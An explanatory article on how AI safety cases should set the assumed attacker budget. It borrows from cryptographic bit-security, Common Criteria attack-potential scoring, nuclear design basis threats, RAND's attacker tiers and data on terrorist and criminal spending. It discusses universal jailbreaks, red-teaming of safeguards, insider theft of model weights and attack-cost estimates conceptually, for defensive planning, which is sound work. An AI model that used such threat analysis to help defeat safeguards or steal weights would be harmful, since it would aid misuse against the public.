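# How much attacker effort AI safety arguments should assume

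## What an assumed attacker budget is

In AI safety, the attacker budget is the money, computing power ("compute"), expertise and time that the author of a safety argument assumes an attacker will devote to defeating a system, plus any access or infrastructure the attacker already has. The assumption matters when a developer argues that people will not get dangerous help from a model, for instance with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, or that nobody will steal the model. Either argument can hold for a lone amateur but fail for an intelligence service.

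A safety case sets out this kind of argument in full. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Its author breaks a broad claim into smaller, testable ones. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) presents one for a hypothetical AI assistant. The top claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards running, does not push expected harm above a threshold T, which a developer might measure in deaths per year or in dollars.

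Safeguards are measures that stop a deployed model from giving harmful help. A developer can train the model to refuse a request for malware, run a second program (a classifier) that blocks harmful answers, and ban accounts that keep asking. A universal jailbreak is a reusable method that defeats safeguards across many harmful requests in a domain. Someone who has one can ask any question about, say, pathogens and get as full an answer as the model would give without safeguards. Developers pay people, called a red team, to attack the system and find such methods before attackers do. Typically, a contractor earns a bonus for each forbidden question they get the model to answer.

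Someone who copies a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, can run it without the developer's safeguards. They also avoid the cost of training it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), notes that training OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while running a model of that period cost less than half a cent per 750 words or so.

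### Completing the claim

Nobody can check a developer's claim that "the safeguards hold" unless the developer also states who is attacking, with what resources, for how long, and how likely the attacker is to get through.

A claim about attacks is hard to test if it leaves out the time. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, points out that a prediction with no date can never be proved false, because the event may always happen later. Herley had used a six-letter lowercase password at a large online shop for fifteen years without trouble, but even that does not refute someone who insists that the password will one day be broken. If "the safeguards hold" has no time limit, one successful attack refutes it, but no period without one can confirm it. Vagueness about resources is just as bad. If the claim concerns "a sufficiently motivated attacker", a critic can respond to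 any failed attack by saying that the attacker lacked motivation, and Herley notes that nobody can convincingly show that the condition was met.

The complete version of the claim has three numbers in it:

*An attacker with budget B succeeds within time t with probability at most p.*

Cryptographers developed this way of stating security claims. In *Practice-Oriented Provable-Security*, Bellare (1999) complained that theorists spoke of "negligible" chances when practitioners needed figures. He offered theorems stating that an adversary who runs for time t and sees a certain number of authenticated messages can forge a new one with at most a stated probability. These figures let readers compare how secure two schemes are, instead of only classing each as secure or not.

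An assumed attacker budget needs both a limit on effort and a non-zero p. *Lecture Notes on Indistinguishability* (Reyzin, 2019) shows why for encryption. If the attacker has unlimited time, tolerating some chance of success helps little, because the secret key must still be at least half as long as the message. A gigabyte file would need a key of at least half a gigabyte. If the attacker's time is limited but the success probability must be exactly zero, short keys still fail, because a program that does almost no work already does slightly better than chance.

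In the full form, B includes the attacker's working hours, and t is the calendar period that the claim covers. Ten people working for a month and one person working for ten months put in the same number of working hours, but a claim with a t of three months covers only the first case.

The probability p applies to a single attacker. RAND's experts scored how feasible attacks were per operation, and RAND warns that the chance of at least one success is higher when many such operations are likely. If 100 attackers try independently and each has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

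The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* already advises developers to start by stating what their safeguards must achieve, preferably along with the threat actors (the people, groups or states that might attack) and any assumptions about them. Developers do not consistently do this. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, collected every description of an attacker in the chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber domains from the safety policies of twelve leading developers, as they stood in April 2026. Microsoft's policy described "a well-resourced and expert actor" but gave no figures. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker at all.

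Magic, a small AI developer, came closest to the full form. Its 2024 policy described a danger level at which a malicious actor with the skill of a talented computer-science undergraduate, spending three months and $1 million of compute, has "a substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure. The policy specifies expertise, compute and time, but gives the probability of success, p, in words rather than as a number.

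### The parts of a budget

People quote budgets in money because it is easy to write down, but a sum alone describes an attacker badly. Much depends on which other parts of the budget the money can buy.

Compute is the easiest resource to buy. An attacker can rent it by the hour or buy the chips; Zhang puts the price of a high-end Nvidia H100 at roughly $40,000. For an attacker using a model through its developer's service, compute means the number of attempts and the length of the model's reasoning, and the developer charges for it.

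Zhang distinguishes skill with AI systems, which ranges from typing questions into a chat window to altering a model's weights, from knowledge of the harmful field. An attacker may have one without the other. Money can buy much of both. An attacker can hire specialists or sometimes buy the finished product of their work. RAND uses the example of an estimate that a method for taking over a computer through the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop. But some expertise is hard to buy. Much laboratory skill is tacit, meaning that people learn it by doing the work and cannot write it down for a buyer. In the research on weapons programmes that Zhang draws on, lacking this skill is a binding constraint. There is also no open market for knowledge that is years ahead of anything public.

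With enough money, an attacker can hire more people and finish sooner, up to a point. But an attacker with a large payroll and only a week can't wait for a good moment or learn from failed attempts the way one with six months can.

The resources an attacker already holds are the hardest to convert into other resources. Zhang distinguishes infrastructure, which an actor controls now, from financial capacity, which is what the actor could still acquire. Infrastructure also differs in whether the actor owns it or uses it with someone else's permission. For example, a university laboratory is valuable to a rogue researcher only until the university revokes their access.

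Insiders show that access can make up for a lack of money and skill. RAND sorts attacking operations into five tiers of operational capacity, from a lone amateur to a state's top-priority operation. In the version of the scale reproduced in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a disgruntled employee shares the middle tier with a team of ten experienced professionals who have up to $1 million to spend. The employee has far less money and skill but can already reach sensitive systems, and RAND groups the two because a robust defence against either takes a comparable investment. An outsider with money may be able to bribe an employee, but placing a recruit inside the company takes time because the recruit has to earn trust at the same pace as everyone else. Attackers in the top tier have infrastructure and access that took decades to develop,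 so a newcomer with the same $1 billion would not be as capable.

The parts of an attacker budget also vary independently, which Zhang illustrates with two invented profiles. The first is a radicalised researcher with graduate training in microbiology who works alone, has less than $1,000, knows AI only through consumer chatbots, and has several months to use a shared university laboratory. The second is a criminal group of five with between $50,000 and $1 million, good technical command of AI tools, little knowledge of their target, and less than a week before they move on. A developer who described both as "moderately capable actors" would test for the wrong thing in at least one case, because the researcher wants help with planning and the criminals want facts about the target. A developer who measured budgets only in dollars would dismiss the researcher, who may well be the more worrying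 of the two.

### Capacity, willingness and cost

Discussions of attacker budgets tend to run together three quantities that can differ by orders of magnitude. Capacity is what an attacker could spend. Willingness is what the attacker would spend on this particular goal. Cost is what the attack takes. An attack is to be expected only when capacity and willingness both exceed cost, or in symbols, when

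min(capacity, willingness) > cost.

Suppose that stealing a certain model costs $5 million. A criminal gang that hopes to resell it would spend $20 million but has only $1 million, so it doesn't attack. A state with a cyber budget in the billions thinks the model is worth only $2 million of effort, so it doesn't attack either. A second state, no richer than the first, thinks the model is worth $50 million and attacks. Predicting who will attack requires considering both capacity and willingness, because capacity alone would make the two states look equally threatening and willingness alone would make the gang look like a threat.

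The safety case by Clymer and colleagues uses all three quantities under other names. For capacity, it assumes that attackers are novices, individuals with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 available. It treats willingness as a distribution, since some would-be attackers give up after a few weeks and a few persist for much longer. It measures willingness in time rather than dollars, and counts an effort as an attempt only if the person spends more than two weeks on it. Cost comes from the red team, whose members record how long they need to get a given number of harmful requests past the safeguards.

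Developers need to keep these quantities separate to use a red team's result. If a red team needs forty hours to defeat a model's safeguards, that figure measures the effort required, but it isn't enough to decide whether to release the model. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* frames the problem as one of setting thresholds, which means deciding what a developer should measure and what value corresponds to a given level of risk. Forty hours is plenty if nearly everyone who would misuse the model gives up after ten, but very little if the people of concern are prepared to work for months.

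An attacker's willingness to act depends on risk as well as cost. RAND asked experts to rate how feasible each route to stealing model weights was. A high score required that the weakness exist, that the attacker be able to exploit it, and that the attacker be willing to do so given the cost and the risk. A group that could easily afford an attack may still hold back for fear of arrest or retaliation.

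The cost of an attack depends on the attacker. The $500,000 price of the browser attack applies to someone starting from nothing. States maintain a stock of such tools and reuse them, so, as RAND stresses, their marginal cost for one more operation is much lower than the total cost. A safety case that compares a state's budget with the full market price will therefore make the system look harder to break than it is. The author can avoid this by pricing the attack for that particular attacker or by counting the existing stock in the budget as infrastructure the attacker already holds.

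The B in the full form is best read as the lesser of the resources an attacker has and the resources the attacker is willing to use. If an author sets B by capacity alone, every chatbot has to be defended against the entire resources of a major government, even if the government would use few of them on an attack. Setting B by willingness alone overstates the budget of a highly motivated attacker who has no money.

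### Too small and too large

An author who sets B too low gets false assurance from tests that come back clean only because nobody tried very hard. Something like this has already happened in evaluations of cyber ability. Zhang cites work by the AI Security Institute in which models succeeded more often at cyber tasks when testers let them generate more text, and concludes that earlier evaluations, which allowed less text, had systematically underestimated what an attacker with the model could do. According to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, the institute advises reading any estimate of a model's cyber risk together with the compute budget used to produce it.

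Every safety case fails if it assumes the worst and puts no limit on B. An attacker with unlimited money doesn't need to get past a model's safeguards or steal its weights, since RAND observes that anyone with enough compute, data and know-how can reproduce the weights from scratch. Better safeguards can't change this result, so the result gives a developer no reason to improve them.

It gives no way to choose among improvements either. Herley argues that security advice based on speculation about attackers can only grow, because any newly imagined attack justifies adding a measure and no observation can justify dropping one. Defenders with limited funds still have to leave some measures out, and they end up choosing which ones by taste. Clymer and colleagues see a similar danger in evaluations that keep adding caution, which risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily.

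A made-up example shows what is at stake between the extremes. Take two models, X and Y, and suppose that these are the chances that one attacker defeats the safeguards within a year:

| Attacker budget | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0% | 0% |
| $10,000 | 2% | 10% |
| $1 million | 60% | 20% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 100% |

Both models look perfectly safe against an attacker with $100 and completely unsafe against one with unlimited funds. They differ only in the middle rows, where X is safer against an attacker with $10,000 and Y is safer against one with $1 million.

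## How cryptography, product certification and nuclear security set the attacker's budget

Somebody has to decide how much attacker effort an AI safety case should assume, and its author can borrow a method from three older fields. Cryptographers make attacks require so much computation that the attacker's exact budget hardly matters. Laboratories that certify security products score the effort an attack takes and compare the score with a fixed scale. In nuclear security, a regulator describes an attacker that every power plant has to prepare for.

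### Cryptography: a very large margin

Cryptographers measure a system's strength in bits. A system has n bits of security if the best known attack on it takes about 2ⁿ operations, where one operation is roughly the work of trying one key. If no known attack is better than trying every key, an n-bit key gives n bits of security. If attackers know a shortcut, the key has to be longer for the same security. *Cryptographic keylengths*, a guide from the security vendor AQtive Guard, puts both AES-128, a widely used cipher with a 128-bit key, and RSA-3072, which has a 3,072-bit key, at 128 bits of security. Breaking either would take about 3.4 × 10³⁸ operations.

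If one dollar buys 10¹⁸ operations, breaking 128-bit security costs $3.4 × 10²⁰, or 3.4 million years of the world's economic output at $100 trillion a year. If that assumed price is a thousand times too high, the cost is still 3,400 years of world output. At the original price, an attacker who spent $1 billion trying keys would have about a 3 in a trillion chance of finding the right one. If computing halved in price every two years, the attacker would gain only one bit in that time, and 128-bit security would take 96 years to become as cheap to break as 80-bit security is now.

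The defender needs very little extra storage and computing to get this margin. One more bit of key doubles the number of keys to try, so at the same price per key tried, an attack on 80 bits costs $1.2 million and an attack on 81 bits costs $2.4 million. The defender has only one extra bit to store and process. Moving from AES-128 to AES-256 multiplies the attacker's search by 3.4 × 10³⁸. It doubles the length of the defender's key and requires about 40% more computing, since AES-256 uses 14 rounds of encryption and AES-128 uses ten.

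In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets the minimum security strength, so a company that follows its guidance doesn't have to specify who might attack it. AQtive Guard cites that guidance, Barker's *Recommendation for Key Management* (2020), to say that 80 bits is no longer adequate, and treats 128 bits as the modern baseline. An attack on 80-bit security costs $1.2 million, which is too little to deter many attackers. A draft revision from NIST (2025) adds algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers and leaves the dates on which algorithms gain or lose approval to a separate document.

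The exponent is the weak point, because nobody has proved that breaking AES-128 takes 2¹²⁸ operations. That figure is based on the best known attack, and a better attack would lower it even if attackers' budgets stayed the same. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a faster attack on a weakened form of AES, which researchers found using the company's Claude Mythos Preview model. According to Human Progress' *AI model finds new flaws in weakened encryption*, the attack was 200 to 1,000 times faster than earlier human work, which amounts to a loss of about 8 to 10 bits. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* explains that the weakened cipher had seven rounds, so the result does not reach the full ten-round AES-128. Even if the full cipher lost ten bits, the error would be no larger than the thousandfold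 one considered above.

A larger advance can remove the margin altogether. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that tests of their unreleased models had exposed flaws in certain cryptographic methods on which the internet relies. Each company made its discovery independently. The flaws are mathematical and, the companies wrote, "have always existed". So anyone who had estimated the effort of attacking the affected systems from their supposed strength had overestimated it, at least for an attacker who already knew of the flaw. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods, so outsiders cannot work out how many bits of security remain. They saw no immediate threat to the public. NIST's post-quantum standards rest on different mathematics and are unaffected. Because these standards already existed, both companies could respond by bringing forward their own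 systems' move to them, from several years away to the first half of 2027.

Defenders may also disagree about how much an attack has reduced a security margin. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), by the cryptographer Matthew Green, contrasts attacks that break a scheme outright within hours, which anyone can confirm by running the code and watching it recover keys, with improvements to attacks that remain impractical. To verify those improvements, people have to check the reasoning, and even a computer-checked proof needs an expert to confirm that it proves the right statement.

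### Product certification: points for effort

Makers of smart cards and electronic locks can't count on a margin like that, because a skilled person with the right tools may defeat the product in weeks. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of IT products, an evaluator therefore scores the effort. The official table in Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), the standard's evaluation methodology, has five factors. Here they are, applied to an invented attack on an electronic door lock:

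| Factor | Range of points | Invented attack | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time, including the search for a weakness | 0 (a day or less) to 19 (over six months) | Three weeks | 4 |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) to 8 (experts in several fields) | One expert | 6 |
| Knowledge of the target | 0 (public) to 11 (known to a few individuals) | Documents the maker shares under a non-disclosure agreement | 3 |
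| Window of opportunity | 0 (unlimited access) to 10 (at least a month, or at least 100 samples) | A few hours at the lock | 1 |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) to 9 (several kinds of custom-built equipment) | Specialised tools, obtainable with some effort | 4 |
| **Total** | | | **18** |

A total of 10 to 13 means that the attack requires an attacker of "Enhanced-Basic" potential, 14 to 19 "Moderate" and 20 to 24 "High". The invented attack totals 18, so a Moderate attacker could carry it out. The lock can still pass as resistant to Enhanced-Basic attackers, but this one attack prevents it from passing as resistant to Moderate ones. If the evaluator instead decides that the documents are "sensitive", meaning that the maker restricts them to particular teams, knowledge scores 7 and the total rises to 22. The lock then passes as resistant to Moderate attackers, although nothing about it has changed.

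The maker chooses the level before the evaluation, usually from a study of likely threats. The maker can list the attacks that must not succeed, score each from the same table, and claim a level at least as high as the highest score. The evaluator then looks for weaknesses and tests them, though sometimes a calculation is enough. In a worked example from Common Criteria, users choose codes of at least four digits, with no repeated digits and no simple runs, which leaves 5,026 possible codes at the shortest length. A lockout after repeated failures limits an attacker to 60 guesses an hour, so finding a code takes about 42 hours on average. That attack scores 1 point, too few for the product to pass at any level.

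Points let the evaluator compare resources that are hard to convert into money. Working for three months instead of two adds 3 points, and so does replacing a layman with someone who knows how products of this type behave. Some of the values look strange at the extremes. A layman with public information, ordinary equipment, unlimited access and more than six months scores 19, even after ten years, so time alone never raises an attack above Moderate. The methodology describes the values as "not mathematically proven" and allows for adjusting them to the technology.

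The table has no row for the attacker's willingness. Common Criteria separates three things that people mean by a "motivated" attacker: that an attack is likely, that the target is valuable, and that the attacker will commit real skill and resources. Except at the extremes, it is difficult to derive a probability of attack from these, so the maker considers motivation when choosing a level and the evaluator scores only what the attack requires. The result includes the attacker's budget, but not the probability of an attack or the number of people who will try.

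Certification works when the evaluator is about as good at finding attacks as the attackers at the chosen level. It tells a buyer much less about stronger attackers. FMV's *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment*, from the Swedish certification body, says that an evaluation against Basic attackers would not consider attacks needing Moderate potential or more, and that evaluators typically don't even recognise weaknesses that take a great deal of effort to exploit. An empty list of remaining problems may therefore mean only that nobody looked for attacks at those higher levels. The vulnerability analysis also excludes weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms, so a product could keep its score even if the algorithms it relies on were broken.

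A score can also go out of date when attackers share their work. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices*, guidance from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, has evaluators score the effort of finding an attack and the effort of carrying it out separately, then add the two. That total is right for the first attacker, but it overstates the effort for someone who downloads a published script and only has to carry out the attack.

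### Nuclear security: the regulator describes the attacker

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), not the companies that would have to pay for the defence, decides which attackers nuclear power plants must be ready for. Since the late 1970s it has issued a design basis threat, which describes those attackers' number, training, weapons and tactics. *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examines how the NRC revised this description after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

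NRC staff began with reports from intelligence agencies. For each weapon or tactic, they asked which groups had used it, how often, in what sort of country and against what sort of target. They set the number of attackers within the size range of most known terrorist cells, and rejected a larger number because a bigger group would be more likely to be discovered. The commissioners then voted on the resulting threat description. Each plant had to write a security plan against the new threat, and the NRC tested the plans with mock attackers limited to the numbers and weapons in the description. By November 2005 it had tested 20 of the 65 sites.

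The trouble came in between, when the NRC sent a draft to the nuclear industry and asked what a private guard force could reasonably defend against and at what cost. The industry's trade body, the Nuclear Energy Institute, replied that defending against one proposed weapon would cost $1 million to $7 million per site, plus up to $2 million a year. Across 65 sites, that comes to an initial $65 million to $455 million. The institute also objected to other weapons, the size of the vehicle bomb and the inclusion of a violent insider. The NRC staff later dropped several weapons and cut the bomb to the size the institute had proposed.

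GAO concluded that the process "created the appearance" that cost had driven these changes, but not that it had actually done so. Its reasons were that the same staff were weighing intelligence and hearing the industry's objections at the same time, and that they adopted changes the industry wanted although the intelligence had not changed. NRC officials attributed the changes to further analysis. The decision on the bomb is the easier of the two to defend, because officials at both the NRC and the Department of Energy told GAO that most vehicle bombs in terrorist attacks had been smaller than the one finally adopted. The staff also kept the insider, despite an estimated cost of $2 million to $8 million per site for equipment and another $5 million a year for personnel.

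The commissioners' own changes are harder to justify from the record. They removed two more weapons for which the staff had strong intelligence, and gave no reason in the document summarising their decision. In their individual votes, one commissioner thought the weapons typical of an enemy state. Another accepted that the threat had grown but asked whether private guards could reasonably be expected to meet it. A third would have kept the weapons and told GAO that defending against one of them was affordable. GAO accepted that commissioners may consider what is reasonable for a private force, but asked them to write down the criteria.

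In its reply, the NRC rejected "any implication of arbitrariness" and argued that the voting record explained the decisions well enough and that detailed criteria could unduly restrict the commissioners' judgement. It had deliberately consulted the industry during the threat analysis, to improve security quickly after the attacks, and had since gone back to doing the two in sequence. According to GAO's later record of its recommendations, the NRC also assigned the initial evaluation of outside comments to a branch other than the one that assesses threats.

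Under a 1967 NRC rule, *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States*, a nuclear plant does not have to protect against attacks by an enemy of the United States. Officials told GAO that the rule arose from worries about a Cuban attack on a plant in Florida. The exclusion is defensible because the US government has armed forces to deal with such enemies. An AI developer that leaves foreign states out of its safety case would need to show who, if anyone, is dealing with them instead.

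Arguments about cost continue. In June 2026 the NRC proposed replacing many of its detailed security requirements with broader performance goals. In *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), it estimates net savings of $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate, and promises to maintain protection against credible threats. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, replied in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that the rule's clear objective was to save reactor owners money.

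### Which conditions AI safeguards meet

AI developers have a much smaller security margin than cryptographers. Nobody has shown that a small addition to a model's safeguards reliably doubles the work of defeating them, let alone that a developer can keep making such additions. Suppose that years of improvement raise the time a red team needs from ten hours to a thousand. That is a large achievement, but it amounts to less than seven bits of security. A single advance that made attacks a thousand times faster would more than cancel that gain, whereas a 128-bit cipher would lose only about ten bits and still have enough. An author arguing about safeguards therefore has to estimate the attacker's budget carefully, because a tenfold error can reverse the conclusion.

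Scoring effort is a closer fit, since a red team can report its hours, knowledge and access, but the existing point values may not suit AI safeguards. A universal jailbreak might take one expert forty hours, spread over a working week, with public information, ordinary equipment and an ordinary account. The official table would give it 1 point for time, 6 for expertise and none for the rest. With a total of 7, the safeguards would fail at every level. That may be too harsh, because the table was not designed for chatbots and because a safety case like the one by Clymer and colleagues can tolerate some successful attacks. A developer who borrows the five factors would have to work out new weights and then add the missing p.

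It is unclear whether any AI regulator has an attacker definition drawn from intelligence, even where the law places duties on AI developers. A regulator could have one without publishing it, as the NRC keeps the details of its own definition secret. In public documents, such as the twelve safety policies that Zhang collected, developers write their own descriptions of attackers. Their position is more awkward than that of the NRC's staff, because developers must also pay for the defences. A developer can still adopt the two remedies that GAO recommended. It can separate the people who assess the threat from those who bear the cost of meeting it, and write down in advance what would justify leaving an attacker out.

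## Attacker tiers and what non-state attackers have spent

Developers who have to write their own description of an attacker can start from the systems RAND and Zhang have each published for sorting attackers by their resources, and from researchers' estimates of what real terrorists and criminals spent.

### RAND's five tiers

RAND's tiers of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, describe single operations, not organisations. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the definitions, which set these rough upper limits:

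| Tier | People | Time | Money | Infrastructure and prior access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | $1,000 | None |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access |
| OC3 (outsiders) | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure, no access |
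| OC3 (insider) | An employee, such as a senior researcher | Not stated | Much less than the outsiders | Access to sensitive resources |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help, such as legal cover |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of anything public | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The same group can run operations in several tiers. A capable gang that sends one crude attack to thousands of companies is running an OC2 operation at most, but if it spends months and hundreds of thousands of dollars on a single company, the operation is OC3.

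Budgets are a poor guide to how far apart the tiers are. The budget grows a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 but only tenfold from OC3 to OC4, and it is $100,000 per person in both OC3 and OC4. OC4 is more dangerous than OC3 mainly because it has ten times as many people, who work for longer and have a state's support.

With a single scale, each defence can have the same number as the attacker it is meant to stop, as RAND's five security levels do. A policymaker can then require stronger protection for a more capable model by naming a higher number. This only works if a defence against OC4 attackers also stops OC3 attackers, so RAND defines each tier to include the capacities of those below it. RAND presents this as a simplification and invites readers to adjust for the attackers they have in mind.

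The simplification is worst for OC3, because defences against insiders only partly overlap with defences against crime syndicates, even if the two cost about the same. A company with a security budget that looks right for OC3 could spend all of it on keeping outsiders out and still leave a disgruntled researcher free to copy the weights.

RAND's feasibility scores further blur the difference between the syndicate and the insider, because each OC3 score reflects the attacker in the tier who is best at that method of attack. Together, the scores describe someone with a syndicate's skills and an employee's access. That is a cautious basis for designing defences, but it hardly describes a typical member of the tier. A safety case for a system meant to withstand OC3 attackers should therefore give separate evidence for the syndicate and the insider.

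The scale also suits theft better than misuse. RAND wrote it to classify people trying to steal model weights, so in the lower tiers "expertise" means expertise in information security. Zhang's radicalised microbiologist, who has little money or computing skill, would rank at the very bottom. In its safety policy, as quoted by Zhang, Google DeepMind also expects that the people who would get the most help with such weapons are unlikely to pose a serious threat of theft at the OC3 level.

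### Zhang's six attributes

Zhang avoids the single scale by rating six attributes separately: skill with AI systems, knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Infrastructure has four tiers and each of the others has five, which allows 12,500 different profiles. Three of the attributes have numerical boundaries:

| Tier | Money | Time | People |
|---|---|---|---|
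| 1 | Under $1,000 | Under a day | Up to about 4 |
| 2 | $1,000 to $50,000 | A day to a week | About 4 to 12 |
| 3 | $50,000 to $1 million | A week to a month | 12 to 30 |
| 4 | $1 million to $10 million | One to six months | 30 to 100 |
| 5 | Over $10 million | Over six months | 100 or more |

An attacker can be in different tiers for different attributes. RAND's OC3 syndicate is in tier 3 for money, tier 4 for time and tier 2 for people. The microbiologist is in tier 1 for money and people but tier 4 for time. A developer who fills in all six attributes can see that a one-afternoon test would not represent either attacker.

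Profiles this detailed cannot be ranked from weakest to strongest. Nobody can say in general whether a rich, hurried attacker is more dangerous than a poor, patient one, so a regulator cannot simply require protection "up to" a given profile. RAND's scale is better for setting a requirement, and Zhang's profiles are better for designing the test that checks it.

Each of RAND's five budgets falls into a different one of Zhang's five money tiers. This agreement only weakly supports either scheme, because Zhang drew on RAND's definitions when choosing the attributes. But Zhang offers separate evidence for the boundaries, describing them as natural clusters in what attackers have spent and checking them against the prices of computing, hacking tools and laboratory equipment.

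### What terrorists and criminals spent

The evidence is best for small sums. *The financing of jihadi terrorist cells in Europe* (Oftedal, 2015) used court documents and press reports to estimate the costs of 40 cells that plotted attacks in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013. Three cells had spent nothing when the authorities stopped them. Seven spent under $1,000, twenty spent $1,000 to $10,000, five spent $10,000 to $20,000, and three spent more. Oftedal could not estimate the other two. OC2's $10,000 would have covered the costs of three quarters of the cells.

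These figures seem to be in the prices of each plot's year, because Oftedal converts foreign currency at the rates of the time and mentions no adjustment for inflation. In 2026 prices, they would be roughly 1.4 to 2.2 times as high. The typical plot would still be cheap, but a few of the most expensive could cross one of Zhang's boundaries. For example, Oftedal reports an estimate of less than $50,000 for the 2004 Madrid train bombings, which killed 191 people. That could be as much as $85,000 in 2026 prices.

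The estimates also leave out some costs. Oftedal excludes the attackers' rent and food, and counts a foiled plot's costs only up to the day it was foiled. Some cells used training camps that larger organisations had paid for, and the Madrid network traded drugs for stolen mining explosives. In two foiled plots, the planned budget was larger than what the members actually spent. Al-Qaida budgeted up to $50,000 for an attack on the US embassy in Paris in 2001, and in 2004 the leader of a cell in Britain estimated that a radioactive bomb would cost £70,000 (about $128,000 at the time).

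Attacks remained cheap after the period Oftedal studied. ICCT (2017), a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, found that the vast majority of attacks in Europe did not need large sums, and that petty crime helped pay for up to 40% of plots.

Some digital crimes require little spending on computing hardware. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) estimated the computing power needed to repeat past campaigns of disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes using small AI models that anyone can download. Ten older Nvidia chips, which cost thousands of dollars in total on eBay, would provide more computing power than the upper estimate for any of these campaigns. This cost excludes the criminals' labour, and Puri concedes that models this small may not yet be good enough for every task.

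For larger sums there are only a few cases, and the figures measure different things:

| Case | Sum | Prices | What the sum covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 11 attacks | About $900,000 | 2026 | One operation | Zhang |
| Conti, a ransomware gang | $6 million | Around 2022 | A year's salaries, tools and services for the whole gang | Zhang |
| Al-Qaida before September 2001 | $30 million a year | Around 2001 | The whole organisation | Oftedal |
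| Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect | About $69 million | 2026 | A programme to make sarin, a nerve agent | Zhang |

Zhang's figure for September 11 goes back to a study by the staff of the US commission that investigated the attacks. Before adjustment for inflation, it is a little under $500,000. Oftedal's figure for al-Qaida's annual spending is a CIA estimate taken from the same study. The attacks thus cost less than 2% of what the organisation spent in a year, so anyone who had inferred al-Qaida's budget from its most destructive operation would have greatly underestimated it.

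Ransomware gangs lock a victim's files and demand payment to release them. Zhang puts one such gang, Conti, in the $1 million to $10 million tier because it spent $6 million in a year, a figure Zhang takes from the headline of a 2022 article in *Infosecurity Magazine*. That money paid for all of Conti's attacks that year, so it spent much less on any one attack. If it had attacked only ten companies, it would have spent an average of $600,000 on each, which is within OC3's limit.

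Aum Shinrikyo fits RAND's scale least well. Zhang takes the $69 million figure from a 2016 journal article by Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith. That is a little over $30 million in the prices of 1995, when the sect released sarin on the Tokyo subway, and still three times OC4's limit. RAND lists well-resourced terrorist organisations under OC3, so an author who equates "non-state" with OC3, and OC3 with $1 million, would leave Aum out. Despite this spending, the subway attack killed fewer than 20 people, far fewer than the Madrid bombs.

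Zhang's lower boundaries therefore rest on dozens of cases, while each of the three tiers above $50,000 has only one main historical example, too few to call a cluster. Zhang does describe the top tier as preliminary for lack of data.

### How long they planned

Zhang's time tiers rest partly on the American Terrorism Study, a database compiled mainly from US federal court records. Smith, Gruenewald and colleagues, in *Sequencing Terrorists’ Precursor Behaviors*, used it to measure the planning time of attacks and foiled plots between 1980 and 2016. They had usable dates for 272 incidents. They also rated incidents by weapon, with biological weapons and aircraft among the most sophisticated and blunt objects among the least:

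| Planning time | All incidents | Least sophisticated | Most sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 days | 26% | 49% | 6% |
| 21 to 95 days | 26% | 22% | 22% |
| 96 to 285 days | 24% | 20% | 31% |
| 286 days or more | 24% | 9% | 41% |

The median was 108 days and the mean 310, because a few plots lasted for years. The longest took 2,438 days, or nearly seven years. (The median is slightly higher than the table implies, perhaps because Smith and colleagues limited planning times to 1,296 days when they divided the incidents into four groups.)

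Zhang misreports the interquartile range of these results (the span of the middle half of the incidents) as 20 to 95 days. The correct range is about 20 to 285 days, although Zhang's next sentence lists the four groups correctly. A developer who relied on the wrong range might set the time limit t at 95 days, expecting to cover three quarters of plots. That limit would cover only about half of all plots, and 28% of those with the most sophisticated weapons.

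Zhang also writes that about 5% of cases involved less than a day of planning, that one in five took no more than ten days, and that 98% concluded within three years. In the original, these are shares of preparatory acts, such as buying materials or watching a target, not of cases. Someone who plots for two years and buys batteries on the morning of the attack adds one act to the "less than a day" group, so Zhang's figures make terrorists look more impulsive than they were.

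For hackers, Zhang relies on the security firm Mandiant, which reports how long intruders had been inside a network before anyone detected them. The median in 2025 was 14 days, and about 12% had been there for more than six months. Zhang acknowledges that this covers a different phase of the operation, since it leaves out the preparation before the break-in. The median also depends on how quickly victims notice intruders, so it could fall even if attackers were just as patient as before.

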